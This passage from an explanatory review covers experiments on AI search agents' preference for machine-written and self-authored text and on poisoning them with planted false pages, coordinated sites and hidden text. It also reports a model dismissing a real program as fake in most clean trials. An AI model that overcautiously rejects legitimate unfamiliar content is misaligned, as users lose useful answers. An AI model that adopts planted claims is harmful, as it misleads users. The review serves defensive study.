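where $P_Q(w)$ and $P_D(w)$ are the frequencies of word $w$ in the queries and the documents. This limit is highest when the two sets of frequencies are identical. Across the collections, the difference in how well human and machine vocabulary matched the queries had a correlation of at least 0.93 with each method's preference.

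A research agent writes its own queries, so human-written pages may lose the advantage they get from a person's wording. The agent could search once with the user's original words and once with its own, then combine the results. For the dehumidifier report, technical terms such as "litres per day" might help more than either, because human and AI authors both have to use them.

### Models choosing between human and AI descriptions

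A language model can also be biased when it reads the pages that a search returns. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from research on job discrimination, in which an evaluator sees comparable candidates who differ in a signal of identity. In their version, a model chooses between two comparable items, one described by a person and the other by a language model. According to Search Engine Journal's *AI Systems Often Prefer AI-Written Content, Study Finds*, the descriptions covered products, scientific papers and films.

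On average, the models chose the item with the AI-written description more often than people did. The comparison with people matters because AI descriptions may be clearer or more persuasive. As an invented example, suppose people choose the AI-described item 60% of the time and models choose it 80% of the time. Better writing could explain the 60%, but the extra 20 percentage points must come from something that affects models more than people.

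This does not fully answer the objection that the AI text was better. The models may have noticed useful details that the people missed, and people have biases of their own. But for a shopping agent, even a real difference in writing quality would be a poor reason to choose a product.

Laurito and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and several open-weight models, so the preference may be stronger or weaker in current models. If it persists, publishers have another reason to use AI. The researchers warn of a "gate tax", in which people must pay for AI help to avoid being overlooked by AI systems. The doctor with the rough notes might then have a model polish them mainly so that other models will favour them.

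### Preference for a model's own text

Self-preference is narrower than a preference for AI text in general. Panickssery and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, describe it as a model scoring its own text above other text that human judges consider equally good. They found that models could distinguish their own writing from that of people and other models more often than chance. Training models to get better at this also increased their self-preference, which suggests that recognition contributes to the bias. Familiar wording could be enough to cause it, even if the model doesn't consciously know that it wrote the text.

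*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) examines the same problem in job applications, where candidates write résumés with AI and employers use AI to screen them. According to TRAILS's *AI Hiring Tools May Favor Their Own Work, UMD Study Finds*, models may favour résumés they generated over those written by people or competing models. A general preference for AI prose would not explain a preference for a model's own résumés over a competitor's.

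A web-reading agent based on Claude might therefore find five product lists written by Claude more convincing than an agent based on Gemini would. Using another company's model as a second judge could reduce self-preference, but different companies' models would still make correlated errors.

### When a model reads articles based on its own answers

Druck and Smith tested what this preference could do over time. They ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, making over a million calls to the models. At the start of each simulation, a model answered a question ten times from pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had actually cited. The model then expanded one or more of its answers into articles, and these became sources for the next round. The researchers call an article like this self-authored. They ran three versions:

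- In "Replace All", ten new self-authored articles replaced every source in each round, for up to 10 rounds.
- In "Replace One", one self-authored article replaced one original source in each round, for up to 20 rounds.
- In "Search", each round added one self-authored article to a pool that still contained all the originals, and a search tool chose ten passages from the pool. This continued for up to 30 rounds.

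The model saw numbered texts without web addresses, so it couldn't favour a familiar site. The texts appeared in random order, which kept any preference for the first text from consistently helping one source.

A typical question was "Who are the best Twitch streamers currently?" In the first round, all ten of GPT-5.2's answers named Kai Cenat, and two named Squeezie. By the fifth round of Replace One, every streamer appeared either in all ten answers or in none. xQc had risen from half of the answers to all ten, while Ninja, who was common at first, had disappeared. The researchers ran the simulation nine times, and each run ended with a different group of streamers, so the final lists depended partly on chance. A user who asked ten times at the end of any one run would still have seen the same streamers in every answer.

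Druck and Smith call this outcome RAG collapse, after the common abbreviation for retrieval-augmented generation. For questions that compare named things, they counted a round as collapsed if all ten answers mentioned the same ones. For more general questions, GPT-5.2 had to judge that every sampled pair of answers said essentially the same thing. The table shows the share of questions that had collapsed before any self-authored articles arrived and at the end:

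| Version and model | Comparison questions, start | Comparison questions, end | General questions, start | General questions, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace All, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 30% | 91% |
| Replace One, GPT-5.2 Chat | 3% | 88% | 21% | 95% |
| Replace One, Gemini 3 Pro | 3% | 80% | 7% | 69% |
| Replace One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2% | 92% | 11% | 98% |
| Search, GPT-5.2 Chat | 2% | 77% | 32% | 75% |
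| Search, GPT-5.2, larger test | 7% | 74% | 8% | 83% |

Overall, 79.6% of simulations ended in collapse, up from about 8% at the start. As a control, the researchers ran rounds without adding self-authored articles. The answers varied as usual but did not collapse, so repeating the question was not enough to cause collapse.

Most of the damage could come from a single article. After one self-authored article replaced one original source, 22.8% of comparison questions had collapsed, compared with 28.7% when every source was self-authored. Questions whose first answers were longer and named more things were somewhat less likely to collapse.

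The figures for how simulations ended slightly overstate how permanent the collapse was. With Gemini, 80% of comparison questions ended in collapse, but only 44% of all rounds were collapsed. In the larger tests, simulations also stopped once the answers had matched for four rounds in a row, so they would have missed any later recovery.

### Whether the model's own articles were just better

In the second round of Replace One, the model cited 38.9% of the self-authored articles, compared with 9.4% of the original AI-generated sources and 7.4% of the human ones. GPT-5.2 rated the self-authored articles higher than the originals on most measures of quality, particularly on how directly they answered the question, but it rated the two groups equally accurate.

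Druck and Smith then compared only articles that had received top marks for directness, organisation and relevance. The model still cited 38.2% of the self-authored articles and 13.3% of the originals. In a regression that adjusted for all eight quality scores, self-authorship added about 26 percentage points to the citation rate, and authorship by other AIs added nothing.

Using GPT-5.2 to rate the quality of its own articles probably makes this test more conservative, although it may look circular. If the model overrated its own work, adjusting for the ratings would remove part of the bias along with any real difference in quality.

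Scores from one to five can still miss important differences. A self-authored article expands an answer that already combined all the original sources, so it probably supports almost every sentence in the next answer. A model may cite it because it is the most convenient source, without recognising its own style. The researchers accept that they can't separate a preference for the model's style from one for its conclusions. They have not yet tested articles with a different conclusion or by another model.

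Either explanation is a problem for an agent that counts citations as support. If the agent cites a chatbot's summary of two magazine tests more often than the tests themselves, it gives the least independent source the most influence.

The researchers work for Graphite, which sells search marketing, and a finding that one article can change a chatbot's answers could help it make sales. But they have made the raw data public, so others can check the result.

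### What simulated loops can show about the web

RAG collapse resembles an older problem called model collapse. As Druck and Smith explain, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) found that models repeatedly trained on their own output lose variety and eventually produce text unlike the original data. Chance is part of the reason. If somebody rolls a fair die ten times, there is a 16% chance that no 2 appears. In that case, a new die weighted to match those rolls would never land on 2, and neither would any later die based on its rolls.

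Model collapse can damage any answer because the model itself changes. RAG collapse changes only the model's sources, so removing the articles the model wrote should restore most of the variety if the original pages are still available. But RAG collapse can happen much faster, because an answer may depend on ten pages while training uses a large part of the internet.

For an earlier simulation in *Spiral of Silence*, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly added generated text to the collection that a system searched to answer open-domain questions. Machine text consistently ranked above human text, so human writing became less visible. Their simulation mainly shows what happens when retrieval favours machine text, whereas Replace One shows what can happen after retrieval, when a model relies too heavily on one of its sources. Both effects occurred in the Search version, because the search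 tool also returned self-authored passages more often than chance. Druck and Smith cite a 2025 simulation in which different models that shared one database became more alike over time.

These simulations show that a feedback loop can make answers converge. They cannot show how common such loops are on the live web, because the researchers decide how many machine-written articles enter and whether other articles do too. Druck and Smith's simulations added no new human articles, so a Search pool that began with ten originals would be about three-quarters self-authored after 30 rounds. If one human article were added for every self-authored one, the self-authored share would always stay below half. That might not prevent collapse, since one self-authored article in ten was often enough to start it, but new measurements or opinions in the human articles could also make the answers diverge again.

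The original sources provide some evidence about the real web. About 40% of the sources for the comparison questions were already AI-generated, yet only about 3% of the questions in the Replace One test had collapsed at the start. Ordinary machine-written pages had evidently not made ChatGPT's answers uniform by January 2026. However, the researchers could not tell how many of those pages came from the same model's answers to the same questions, the kind of page that caused collapse in the simulations.

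Collapsed answers can be correct. If one dehumidifier is the best, ten answers that all name it are an improvement. The simulations left out factual questions and did not measure whether answers became less accurate.

The experiments give people who build agents reason to distrust an agent's impression that one page is more convincing than another. If an agent favours a ranking of dehumidifiers because it resembles what the agent would have written, it will do so whether or not the ranking is right. An agent should therefore not decide which page to believe by judging which one reads best.

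## Experiments in which research agents meet false pages

A bias towards machine-written text does little harm when the text is true. Researchers have tested what happens when it is false by placing invented pages among an agent's search results and checking what the agent concluded. In most of these experiments, one false page changed a large share of the answers. But a few models from 2026 almost never endorsed the planted claim, though at least one of them also rejected true claims.

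### One false article in an artificial web

Shah and Ozgur (2026), in *The Synthetic Web*, built four small artificial internets so that they would know which articles were true. A language model invented topics, events and facts, then wrote thousands of linked articles for 19 or 20 websites in each internet, including news outlets, blogs, research sites and conspiracy sites. By design, 43% of the sites had low credibility. The researchers kept 587 questions after discarding every one that a strong model could answer without searching.

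An agent could search, which returned titles, snippets and domain names, and it could open any article. It had effectively no limit on either. In the adversarial version, the researchers put one false article at the top of the results for the agent's first search. The article contradicted the true answer with detailed inventions, such as made-up statistics and study names. All the true articles stayed in the index. Each model answered every question ten times in each version:

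| Model | Accuracy without false article | Accuracy with it | Tool calls without it | Tool calls with it | Calibration error without it | Calibration error with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 65.1% | 18.2% | 6.45 | 6.61 | 0.30 | 0.64 |
| o3 | 48.4% | 16.7% | 3.88 | 4.23 | 0.19 | 0.48 |
| o1 | 39.0% | 8.4% | 1.83 | 1.86 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| GPT-4o | 27.2% | 3.8% | 1.14 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.73 |
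| o4-mini | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| o1-mini | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

GPT-5 made only 0.16 more tool calls (searches or opened articles) per question when the false article was present, so the conflict between sources hardly ever led it to look further. Looking further did not always help either. GPT-5 once made 162 calls to build a timeline of regulations and still put the events in the wrong order.

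Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right at that level. If GPT-5 was overconfident at every level, its average stated confidence fell from about 95% to about 82% when the false article appeared. Its accuracy fell by 47 percentage points.

People answered a small sample of the questions from one of the worlds with 98% accuracy without the false article and 93% with it, so the task was possible. The rows for o4-mini and o1-mini are not very informative, because those models almost never searched. GPT-4o averaged 1.13 calls, which implies that it usually searched once and answered from the snippets without opening any pages. GPT-5 is the most informative case because it read more widely and was still misled.

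Shah and Ozgur suggest that models treat a high position in the results as a sign of strong evidence. Their experiment can't test this, because the false article was always at the top. Another possibility is that the false article answered the question more directly than the true ones did.

### Relevance and the publisher's name

An older experiment supports that second explanation. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) collected real web passages that gave opposite answers to disputed questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer. They showed a model one passage from each side and asked it to answer yes or no. A passage's win rate was the share of these pairings in which the model's answer agreed with that passage.

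The researchers then had another model edit the passages. Adding scientific references or making the tone more objective left the win rate unchanged or lowered it. Adding an opening sentence that said the text was about the question raised the win rate substantially. The models tested, which included GPT-4, Claude Instant and three open-weight models, therefore gave more weight to relevance than to signs of care that people look for. GPT-4 was a partial exception, because similarity between question and passage did not strongly predict its choices.

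More recent search agents can still mistake a relevant page for one that answers the question. In *Lazy Grounding*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) added pages that were true but answered a slightly different question. A test of last year's dehumidifier would be a similar case if the user had asked about this year's model. Across 12 combinations of model and test set, accuracy fell by 5.9 percentage points on average and by 17.3 in the worst case. The effect was stronger when the page looked more like a finished answer.

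Wan's team removed web addresses, publishers and dates, so their models could judge credibility only from the text. Later experiments told models the source. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models two conflicting tables about invented people, buildings and products, and attributed each table to an invented source. Most models preferred government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. They also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers.

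Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, attached different publishers' names to texts with the same meaning and asked 12 models to choose between them. Some preferences were sensible. Models chose papers labelled as coming from the *New England Journal of Medicine* 96% of the time for medicine but 19% of the time for computer vision. Telling models to ignore the source had little effect.

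The earlier models never saw a publisher's name, so we can't conclude from this that models learned to value credibility between 2024 and 2026. Newer models do respond to a publisher's name when they see one, but names are easy to fake. Khan's team warns that models often link a familiar brand with web addresses that resemble it, which could help an impostor.

### The same false conclusion in different forms

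Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, measured how much such signs matter when an agent writes a full report. For each of 100 research tasks, they invented a conclusion and checked that it was false. One task was to work out how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst whose orientation is unknown. The false conclusion was that a well-known chemistry program had a new command for this, that the command improved accuracy by at least 17.3%, and that 92% of research groups in the field had adopted it.

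A model then wrote many documents supporting each conclusion, varying the style and the apparent publisher, which might be the "MIT Quantum Simulation Center" or a forum of software enthusiasts. The researchers added these documents to the search results of two open-source research agents, DeerFlow and WebThinker, each running on three different models. They counted a report as misled only if it endorsed the false conclusion as its own, not if it just quoted or disputed it.

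Without a false document, no report contained the false conclusion. With one, an average of 54.7% of reports adopted it. The researchers also tested Google's Gemini Deep Research, supplying the documents as local files while its normal web search stayed on. Apart from the row for one document, the table shows results with up to three false documents:

| What the researchers varied | Six open-source set-ups, average | Gemini Deep Research |
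|---|---|---|
| High-authority publisher | 61.0% | 54% |
| Medium-authority publisher | 57.7% | 46% |
| Low-authority publisher | 46.2% | 8% |
| Research paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Social media post | 37.5% | 28% |
| One document | 54.7% | 27% |
| Three documents | 61.0% | 54% |
| In the first search | 40.5% | Not tested |
| Just before writing the report | 85.5% | Not tested |

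The comparison of publishers is fairly clean, because the instructions to the writing model required equally good prose at every level of authority. The comparison of styles is less clean, because the research papers contained more detail than the posts. The 23.5-point difference may partly reflect how much evidence a document appeared to contain. Even so, an agent researching dehumidifiers could still be misled by a sales page that its owner had formatted as a laboratory report.

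The position of the false documents in the results barely mattered. The average was 66.2% with them at the front of the list and 64.5% with them at the back, which counts against Shah and Ozgur's explanation. Timing mattered much more. An agent could still drop an early false document as it searched and summarised further, but it gathered no later evidence to weigh against one that arrived just before it wrote the report.

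Many of the false conclusions concerned things that don't exist, such as the chemistry command. Few web pages will deny that a made-up command exists, so an agent can't rely on finding a contradiction. It has to notice when no other page mentions a supposedly popular feature.

### How agreement persuades

A false claim can be more persuasive when it seems to have several sources. Chen, Ren and colleagues tested this in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (2026), using 44 requests for recommendations about health, finance, law and consumer technology. They replaced up to three of the ten search results with pages promoting a particular product or service, then checked whether the agent recommended it.

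Attacks on an agent using Gemini 3 Flash succeeded 39% of the time with one promotional page, 55% with two pages from different kinds of site, and 77% with three. Extra copies of the same institutional page made almost no difference. The agent evidently discounted obvious copies but counted separate-looking sites as separate evidence, even though all three came from one attacker and were effectively one source.

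Schuster's team found that repetition can sway models even without new sources. When the same social media user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to it from the government agency's table. The switch was almost as strong as when two different users supplied the tables. But listing two users above a single copy of the table had little effect, so these models were responding mainly to repeated text.

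The difference from Gemini's behaviour may come from the models or the tasks. Schuster's models were mostly older and smaller, and they had to choose between two answers instead of writing a recommendation. Either way, removing copies before the model reads the results is a sensible precaution, though it won't catch three differently worded pages with the same owner.

### Agents that resisted

Chen's team compared 13 models in all, and the differences between them were very large:

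| Model | All attacks | One forged institution | Three agreeing sites | Three sites that cite each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.1% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Average of all 13 | 13.4% | 14.2% | 24.8% | 37.2% |

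The first column also includes attacks that hid text in a page's code or put a claim only in the search snippet. These rarely worked. On average, hidden instructions succeeded 0.3% of the time and hidden factual claims 2.4%. For Gemini 3 Flash, the rates were 2.3% and 18.2%, although both were hidden in the same places. Models seem to have become good at refusing commands from a web page, but this does not protect them from its claims.

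Claude Sonnet 4.6 did not endorse the planted product in any of 264 attacked cases. It often pointed out that the suspicious pages might be coordinated and based its answer on the other pages. GPT-5.4-mini did almost as well with very few searches, which the researchers took as a sign that it relied on what it had learned in training. DeepSeek-V4-Pro searched the most of the three, averaging 4.9 searches per case, but was misled more often than the other two. The number of searches is therefore a poor measure of how carefully an agent weighs evidence.

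Relying on prior knowledge should work less well for newer kinds of products. In a smaller test, the researchers asked about one such kind, add-ons for AI agents, and planted three pages recommending an add-on that did not exist. GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in 17 of 18 cases, the larger GPT-5.5 in 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none.

However, Claude was also too cautious when the search results were clean. It dismissed OpenClaw, a real agent program, or its add-ons as fake or unsafe in eight of ten cases, and gave no useful answer in any of the ten. An agent can avoid every false page by rejecting whatever is unfamiliar, but it will also reject the doctor's first post and every new product. Tests of resistance to false pages therefore need to include true but unfamiliar pages too.

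A low success rate can also understate the attacks' influence. Of the attacks that used sites citing each other and failed to get the product recommended, 15% still moved the agent's answer noticeably towards it.

### Recognising a false claim and using it anyway

A model that repeats a false claim can often identify it as false when asked. Zhu's team kept only documents that five search-enabled models, including the three that ran the research agents, had all judged misleading. Each of those three still adopted the false conclusion in 50% to 76% of its reports. An agent can therefore be misled by a page it is able to recognise as false if it doesn't apply that ability while working. The experiment doesn't show that models recognise most false pages, because the researchers removed any that at least one of the five accepted.

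*Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (2026) reports the same gap in newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. The experimenters invented a concept that favoured one product and planted search snippets to support it. Most models could tell that the concept was fake when asked directly, but it still changed how they ranked the products.

Agents may find it hardest to reject a false claim after they have started to build on it. In *Evaluating Deep-Search Agents under Hierarchical Web Evidence Poisoning*, Bi, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed ten agents from first seeing an invented brand to making a final recommendation. The researchers presented the same false claim as a bare assertion, as part of a natural-looking buying guide, or with ratings, certificates and user feedback. The more support the claim appeared to have, the worse the agents were at recognising the evidence as false.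 A prompt urging caution led them to check more often, but checking rarely made them drop a brand they had already accepted as a candidate.

An agent that judges pages only when drafting its answer may therefore judge them too late. It would be safer for the agent to ask "who measured this?" when it first notes a claim, before other conclusions depend on it.

### Whether a tool result carries extra authority

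Search results usually reach a model as a "tool result", a message that the software marks as a tool's output. An agent's own saved notes can return in the same form, so an unchecked guess may later look like a database record. Bronder (2026), in *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, tested whether this format makes a false claim more persuasive.

In Bronder's experiment, Claude Opus 5 had to give an item's colour code or abstain. The model repeated a wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when the code appeared in a tool result, and in none of the 22 trials that could be scored when it appeared in an earlier statement by the assistant. A second run four days later gave 7 of 24 and 0 of 24 (p = 0.005). It is not known why the rate for tool results halved.

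Bronder then made the comparison fairer by announcing two records in advance and placing both in the user's final message, one as a tool result and one as ordinary text. The model repeated the wrong code in 57 of 60 trials when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in the text. The earlier difference therefore probably arose from how the task presented the information, not because the model gives tool results special authority. However, this test could not have detected an advantage for tool results, since the model repeated the wrong code every time it was in the text.

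The first run also included a version of the tool result with extra fields, one of which marked the claim as "unchecked". With these fields, the model still repeated a wrong code in 15 of 24 trials, and it accepted a correct code in only 3 of 12, compared with 11 of 12 without them. The samples are small, and several things changed at once. Still, builders should not assume that a warning label will make a model more accurate, because it may only make the model abstain more, including when the record is right.

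These results come from one model and one artificial task with three colour names. The model had no evidence that the code was wrong, so repeating it may have been a reasonable way to follow the instructions. In a separate run with a free and perfectly reliable checking tool, the model used the tool in all 144 conversations and never gave a wrong code.

### From staged results to the open web

Most of these experiments guarantee that the agent sees the false page, so their percentages are not estimates of how often agents are wrong in ordinary use. In Salesforce's *Poisoning the Well*, researchers inserted a false document directly into the search results of agents running on the gpt-oss models, and about 80% of answers matched the false answer. When the larger model's agent had to find the document among more than 100,000 others, the figure was 22.9%. If the agent was equally easy to mislead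 in both tests, it found the false document for only about 29% of the questions.

The questions were also very hard. Even without false documents, the larger model answered only 21.9% correctly, so it often had no better answer of its own. The planted answers were mistakes that other models had made, which probably made them unusually convincing. Unlike Shah and Ozgur's agents, these agents searched less after encountering the false document, and their stated confidence rose.

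An agent on the real web may also know a magazine's reputation from training, but every publisher in the Synthetic Web was new to it. The experiment may therefore exaggerate the danger of false pages for questions with well-known sources. This matters less for product lists on obscure sites, where an agent on the real web has no reputation to judge by either.

Models wrote the false pages in these experiments, so self-preference could explain some of the results, but there is little sign of it. DeepSeek-V4 Pro wrote Zhu's false documents, and agents running on it adopted those documents' conclusions in 60% and 65% of reports, within the range for the other two models. GPT-5.4-mini wrote the first versions of Chen's false pages and was one of the hardest models to mislead with them.

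The age of the models is a larger limitation. GPT-5 was the strongest model that Shah and Ozgur tested, and they gave it a prompt with no advice on checking sources. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 suggest that some newer models would do much better, but the two experiments used different tasks. Claude Opus 5 is probably the newest model in any of these studies, but Bronder tested it on colour codes rather than web research.

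An agent's resistance to false pages also depends on the software around the model, so a builder can't judge it from a table of models alone. Chen's team moved three models from a simple test program into OpenClaw's default set-up. For attacks with one forged institution, the success rate fell by 11.4 percentage points with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and by 9.1 with MiniMax-M2.7, but rose by 31.8 with Gemini 3 Flash.

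## Field tests and documented attempts to steer agents through published pages

In most laboratory experiments, the agent is certain to see the false page, but on the open web a publisher first has to get the page into the agent's search results. Researchers who posted harmless made-up claims on public websites found that this is often easy when nobody else has written about the subject. It is much less clear how far real political and commercial campaigns have changed the answers that ordinary users get.

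### What ten search services cite

In March 2026, Liu and colleagues put 120 questions to ten AI search services: ChatGPT, Google's AI search, Perplexity, Grok and the Chinese services Doubao, DeepSeek, Kimi, Qwen, Wenxin and Yuanbao. The answers contained 17,211 citations to 6,356 domains.

A few domains received a large share of the citations. The top 20 accounted for 70.8% on Wenxin, the most concentrated service, and 20.5% on DeepSeek, the least concentrated. Two services typically shared only about seven of their top 20 domains. Some services favoured their owners' sites. ByteDance's Doubao gave 25.9% of its citations to ByteDance domains, 13.5 times the share those domains received on the other services.

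Ordinary users can publish on most of the popular domains, including an average of 8.2 of each service's top ten. The researchers tried to open accounts and post on 22 publishing platforms, and found low or medium barriers to both on 15 of them. On 18, new posts appeared within minutes or without visible review. Other companies control who can post on the sites that AI search services choose to cite. Open platforms also host honest first-hand accounts, such as a hobbyist's notes on repairing a compressor, so a cited page isn't necessarily false because it appears on one.

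### Invented topics on the live web

In April 2026, Liu's team published 27 articles on platforms that the services often cited. The articles covered an invented engineering concept called the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", an invented keyboard, and the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers. Each article contained made-up details that the team could recognise in an answer, such as a 94.7% reduction in a fuel-tank fault.

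Eight of the ten services cited the invented concept within seven days. DeepSeek cited none of the three topics. Qwen never cited the concept, even over 15 days, but it cited the other two topics on the first day. The table counts answers from the day each service first cited an article on the topic:

| Topic | Services that cited it | Answers that cited a planted page | Answers that repeated a planted detail |
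|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 | 36.4% | 4.7% |
| Programmers' jobs | 3 | 18.8% | 3.5% |

Across all services, topics and days, including the days before the first citation, 17.5% of 1,004 answers cited a planted page and 7.5% repeated a planted detail. The debate over programmers' jobs already had plenty of coverage, which probably reduced the effect of the new articles. But the three topics differed in other ways, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of existing coverage.

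Citation was a poor guide to influence. Once Perplexity had found the articles about the concept, it cited them in 37.1% of its answers but repeated none of the details. Doubao repeated details in 65.7% of its answers. Repeating a detail does not prove that a service treated the article as reliable, because the team counted whether details appeared and did not score whether the answer expressed doubt.

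The researchers then made up ten more topics, including a snack shop, a toy and a television show, and published three posts about each. They asked all ten services three questions per topic every day for a week. Of the 2,100 answers, 32.4% cited a planted page and 28.8% repeated a planted detail. Every topic appeared in at least one answer except an aroma storage box, whose name the services apparently misread.

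DeepSeek again cited nothing. The citation rate for the other nine services was 36%. DeepSeek's search system might never have retrieved the pages, so its result may not reflect careful checking.

The conditions favored the planted pages because nobody else had written about the invented topics, so the services had no competing account to find. The team also avoided health, finance and politics to prevent harm, so the rates for those subjects are unknown. An agent could still have noticed that every page about a supposedly established concept was only days old, and told the user.

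### Where a page appears, and how long it lasts

To test the effect of the platform, Liu's team wrote five pairs of articles about little-visited travel destinations. The two articles in each pair had the same structure and length but made conflicting claims. One went on a platform that AI search services often cited, and the other on one that they rarely or never cited. In all five pairs, the article on the often-cited platform appeared in answers first. At best, a rarely cited platform needed 20 posts before an answer cited one or repeated a detail from it. On a self-hosted website, 40 posts produced no citation within a week.

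An agent that relies on one search service may therefore see only one side of a disagreement because of where each side was posted. Searching with a second service that draws on other sites may partly solve this problem.

Publishing more articles on one often-cited platform also increased citations, but with diminishing returns. A topic with one article received 24 citations, and a topic with 20 articles received 128. Each article count was tested on a different topic, so the comparison is rough.

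The researchers deleted the original 27 articles after 11 days. Citations fell, but Doubao still cited the deleted material about the concept on days 12 to 15, probably from cached copies. An agent can avoid relying on deleted material by opening each cited page. If the page is gone, the agent should look for the claim elsewhere or mark it as unsupported.

Liu's team also paid a marketing company $14 to promote an invented medical-imaging technique. The company published 13 posts on five platforms within 28 minutes of payment. Within another hour, Doubao cited one of the posts and repeated its invented details. This confirms that such a service exists and can work, but we can't estimate how often it works from one purchase.

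The accounts behind the posts had previously covered unrelated businesses. The team suggests looking for such sudden changes of subject and for near-identical posts published within minutes of each other. It has not tested how often these signs would wrongly flag honest publishers, and a real product launch could also produce a burst of similar posts.

### Research agents that return to the same pages

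Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* that a research agent's different searches often led back to the same few pages. A single planted page might therefore affect the agent's report, even though the agent runs many searches.

Researchers gave three open-source agents 176 questions in 11 groups, such as cancelling a subscription or choosing antivirus software. Depending on the agent, 17% to 23% of the pages retrieved came from eight platforms with user-generated content, mostly Reddit. In at least ten of the 11 groups, each agent retrieved one of these pages for two or more questions. One agent, OmniThink, retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different product-comparison questions. The researchers chose subjects on which people often consult forums, so the overlap is probably smaller for other kinds of question.

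Commercial agents varied widely in how often they cited these platforms. The platforms accounted for 12.1% of citations by Google's Gemini Deep Research, which cited one video about cancelling a cable subscription in its answers to 19 questions. They accounted for only three of the 748 citations by OpenAI's agent. The researchers could not see which pages either agent read but did not cite.

To measure the effect of tampering without changing live pages, the researchers added a short recommendation for an invented business or product to the search results that the three open-source agents received. When one page was altered for each group of questions, 22% to 37% of all reports named the invented item, depending on the agent. Agents encountered the altered page in 57% to 76% of runs, and 38% to 51% of the reports from those runs named the item.

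Longer pages offered only limited protection. In another test, the researchers added about 130 words to full Reddit threads, so the added text made up only 0.5% to 3.9% of everything the agent retrieved. The invented item still appeared in 18% to 31% of reports. Results also varied by subject, as agents readily recommended an invented roadside-assistance service, but one never named an invented cryptocurrency.

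All three agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, already an old model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected every planted recommendation in the laboratory tests by Chen and colleagues, so a newer model might resist these too. But a better model would not necessarily find more varied pages, because that also depends on the search engine.

Zhang and colleagues also tested or costed four defences:

| Defence | Effect on the tampering | Cost in usefulness |
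|---|---|---|
| Block all eight platforms | Excludes the altered pages | Quality score fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5, and citations per report from 14.9 to 12.9 |
| Have a model screen retrieved text | Not measured | 7–11% more model calls for user-generated pages, or 33–61% more for all pages |
| Filter by perplexity or a similar measure | Weak separation (AUROC 0.62–0.68) | A filter against unpredictable text would discard mostly genuine posts |
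| Check the finished report for oddities | Altered reports closely resembled clean ones | Not measured |

Blocking the platforms lowered the score by only 0.04 points, which would be hard to notice, though the researchers warn in the abstract that it degrades reports. They object that the score depends mostly on how well the model writes and does not capture what informal first-hand accounts contribute. Blocking may therefore do no harm on most questions but badly weaken the answers to a few, such as whether a dehumidifier starts to rattle after two years, for which an owners' forum may have the only useful evidence.

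The perplexity filter failed because the planted text was more predictable than genuine posts. The last defence compared reports written with and without the tampering, but these were more alike than two clean reports on related questions. A real agent would also have no clean report for comparison.

Some people are already trying to steer agents through posts on real forums. After the researchers released an early draft, moderators of Reddit communities about medical supplements reported similar attacks and changed how they moderate. The team then simulated 460 supplement questions, and an agent named a non-existent compound in 10% of its reports. The attempts on Reddit are documented, but the harm to users is only estimated from this simulation.

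### The dispute over the Pravda network

The best-known political case is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites. The French government agency VIGINUM exposed over 190 of these sites in February 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper that introduces a language model. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) of NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, mainly to influence AI systems rather than human readers.

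NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories from the network and found that they repeated the falsehoods in 33% of answers. According to The Decoder, the chatbots debunked the stories in another 48% and gave inconclusive answers in 18%.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They entered 13 prompts into ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok, four times from each of two cities, and got 416 answers. Only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site. Most answers that cited one presented its claims as unverified or disputed.

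They blame data voids, which are subjects with so little reliable coverage that a search finds mostly poor sources. Three of their prompts concerned well-known falsehoods that journalists had debunked, and none of the 96 answers to those cited Pravda. The other ten concerned obscure claims, and 34 of the 320 answers to those (about 11%) cited it. Almost all of the 34 came from Copilot, which cited the network in roughly 30% of its answers.

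The choice of questions does not explain the whole difference from NewsGuard's 33%. Even if every answer that supported a falsehood came from the ten obscure prompts, the rate for those prompts would be only 6.6%. Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for using prompts designed to get around safeguards, and for counting some answers that flagged a claim as false. NewsGuard did not publish its full prompts or scoring rules, so outsiders can't tell how much each of these affected its result.

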